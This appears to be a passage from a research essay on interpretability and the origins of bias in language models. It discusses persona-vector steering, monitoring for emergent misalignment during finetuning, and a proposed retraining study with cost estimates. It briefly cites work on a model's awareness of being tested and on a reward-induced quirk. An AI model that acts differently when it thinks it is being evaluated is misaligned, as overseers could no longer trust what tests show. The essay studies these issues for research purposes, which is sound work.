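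Some evidence suggests that these directions matter during training. Adding a persona vector to a model's activations while it trains on harmful data can keep the trait from developing, because the weights no longer have to change to produce it. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) measured the training signal along the "evil" direction and found that adding this vector reversed the signal, from strengthening the trait to weakening it. Other steering vectors did not reverse it.

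Traits like sycophancy are much broader than a stereotype about doctors, and a direction summarises a trait without explaining how the model computes it. Researchers could next test whether the race and gender directions that Karvonen and Marks removed in the hiring task predict which fine-tuning datasets make hiring decisions more biased. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to track such directions during training by running 115 neutral prompts through every checkpoint.

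### A decisive study

None of this work takes a natural bias, names both its mechanism and its origin, and then tests the whole explanation by retraining. The preference for "he" after names of professions is the best candidate, because *Rewriting History* has already shown that editing pronouns in the training text reduces it. A study could start with 40 professions that the text usually pairs with "he" and proceed as follows:

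1. Train five models with a billion weights on the original text, each with a different random seed. Use half of the professions to look for the mechanism, with exact patching and with features.
2. Publish the proposed explanation before going further. It might state that MLP blocks add a "male" signal at the word "doctor", and that the model learned this from passages in which a doctor is "he".
3. Predict the strength of the preference for the other 20 professions, for new sentence patterns and for invented professions. Make a second set of predictions from word counts alone.
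4. Choose 20 of the 40 professions at random and delete enough passages from the training text that "he" and "she" occur equally often with each of them. Retrain with the same five seeds.
5. Retrain after deleting the same amount of randomly chosen text from the same sources, and again after rewriting pronouns in the passages about the 20 professions instead of deleting the passages.

The version with rewritten pronouns is included because deleting the passages also removes their other information about doctors. If deletion reduces the bias but rewriting doesn't, the bias may have fallen only because the model learned less about the profession.

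| Result of deleting the passages | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The bias and the "male" signal weaken only for the 20 chosen professions | The model stores separate associations, and these passages taught them |
| The bias also weakens for untouched professions | The professions share a rule or a general default |
| The bias weakens but the named signal does not | The proposed origin is right, but the mechanism is wrong or incomplete |
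| The signal weakens but the bias does not | Other parts compensate, or the signal was never the main route |
| Random deletion reduces the bias just as much | The passages have no special role |
| Nothing changes | The proposed origin is wrong, or related text is enough to teach the bias |

Five seeds should be enough to detect a moderate effect. If scores vary between seeds as much as the gender scores that Yahia and colleagues measured (a standard deviation of 1.3 points), a difference of about two points between groups of five models would be distinguishable from chance. A new test of professions would have its own level of noise, which researchers could estimate from the first five models.

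Most of the cost would come from retraining. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token. For a billion weights and 100 billion tokens, that is 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 1,300 hours on one A100 running at 40% of its peak speed. Training on the four versions of the text with five seeds each would require 20 runs, or about 27,000 hours, which would cost $53,000 at $2 an hour. A hundred billion tokens should be enough, because most of the rise in OLMo 2 1B's overall stereotype score had occurred by about 42 billion. Training a crosscoder for each run would add less than 1% to the cost.

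Cost rises steeply with model size. The same study would cost about $2.6 million for a model with seven times as many weights, trained on seven times as much text. A cheaper pilot could examine a bias that appears in post-training, such as OLMo 3's shift towards female characters, because researchers would need to repeat only the later stages of training. Szablewski and colleagues have already rerun the preference training of a small OLMo model after changing part of the data.

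A clear result would show whether the suspected data created the parts that interpretability methods find, but only for one bias in small English-language models.

### Whether a dependable fix needs an explanation

Some leading researchers doubt that a complete explanation is worth the effort. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from fully reverse-engineering networks. It now favours problems where progress can be measured on a proxy task. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and using more complex ones only when these fail. Nanda (2025) supports this approach in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* by citing Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet's awareness of being tested, where simple steering was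 more effective than complex methods.

Much of the evidence on bias fits this view. Karvonen and Marks nearly eliminated a hiring bias without learning its mechanism, and OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward without examining the network's internals. On the benchmarks with planted behaviours, text-based tools usually matched or beat those that used the model's internals. A company with a biased product and a few weeks to fix it would be right to start with simple methods.

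*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal reply by an OpenAI researcher, argues that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is really happening, especially when competing hypotheses are hard to tell apart. The aligned Llama model that linked "black" with weapons is such a case, because the right repair depends on whether it treated the word as a race or a colour. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that if internal methods must always beat simpler ones on a metric, only research that does so will survive, whether or not it produces understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post doubts that anyone can foresee the uses of the most important discoveries, and gives Newton's and Darwin's as examples.

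Biderman and colleagues accept that quick repairs are often necessary, but they object that such repairs don't show how to prevent the next failure, and that success with one model is a limited guide to a larger one. The goblin case partly supports them, because OpenAI found the cause too late for GPT-5.5. But finding the responsible reward sooner would have helped, and that required no knowledge of circuits, so the case is a better argument for studying training than for studying mechanisms.

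The proposed study could settle part of this dispute, because it includes predictions made from word counts alone. If word counts predict the results for held-out professions and the effect of retraining as accurately as the internal analysis does, developers who want to prevent this bias don't need to know the mechanism. If the internal analysis predicts better, particularly for invented professions that the counts don't cover, developers will have learned something about the next model that they could not have learned from the data.
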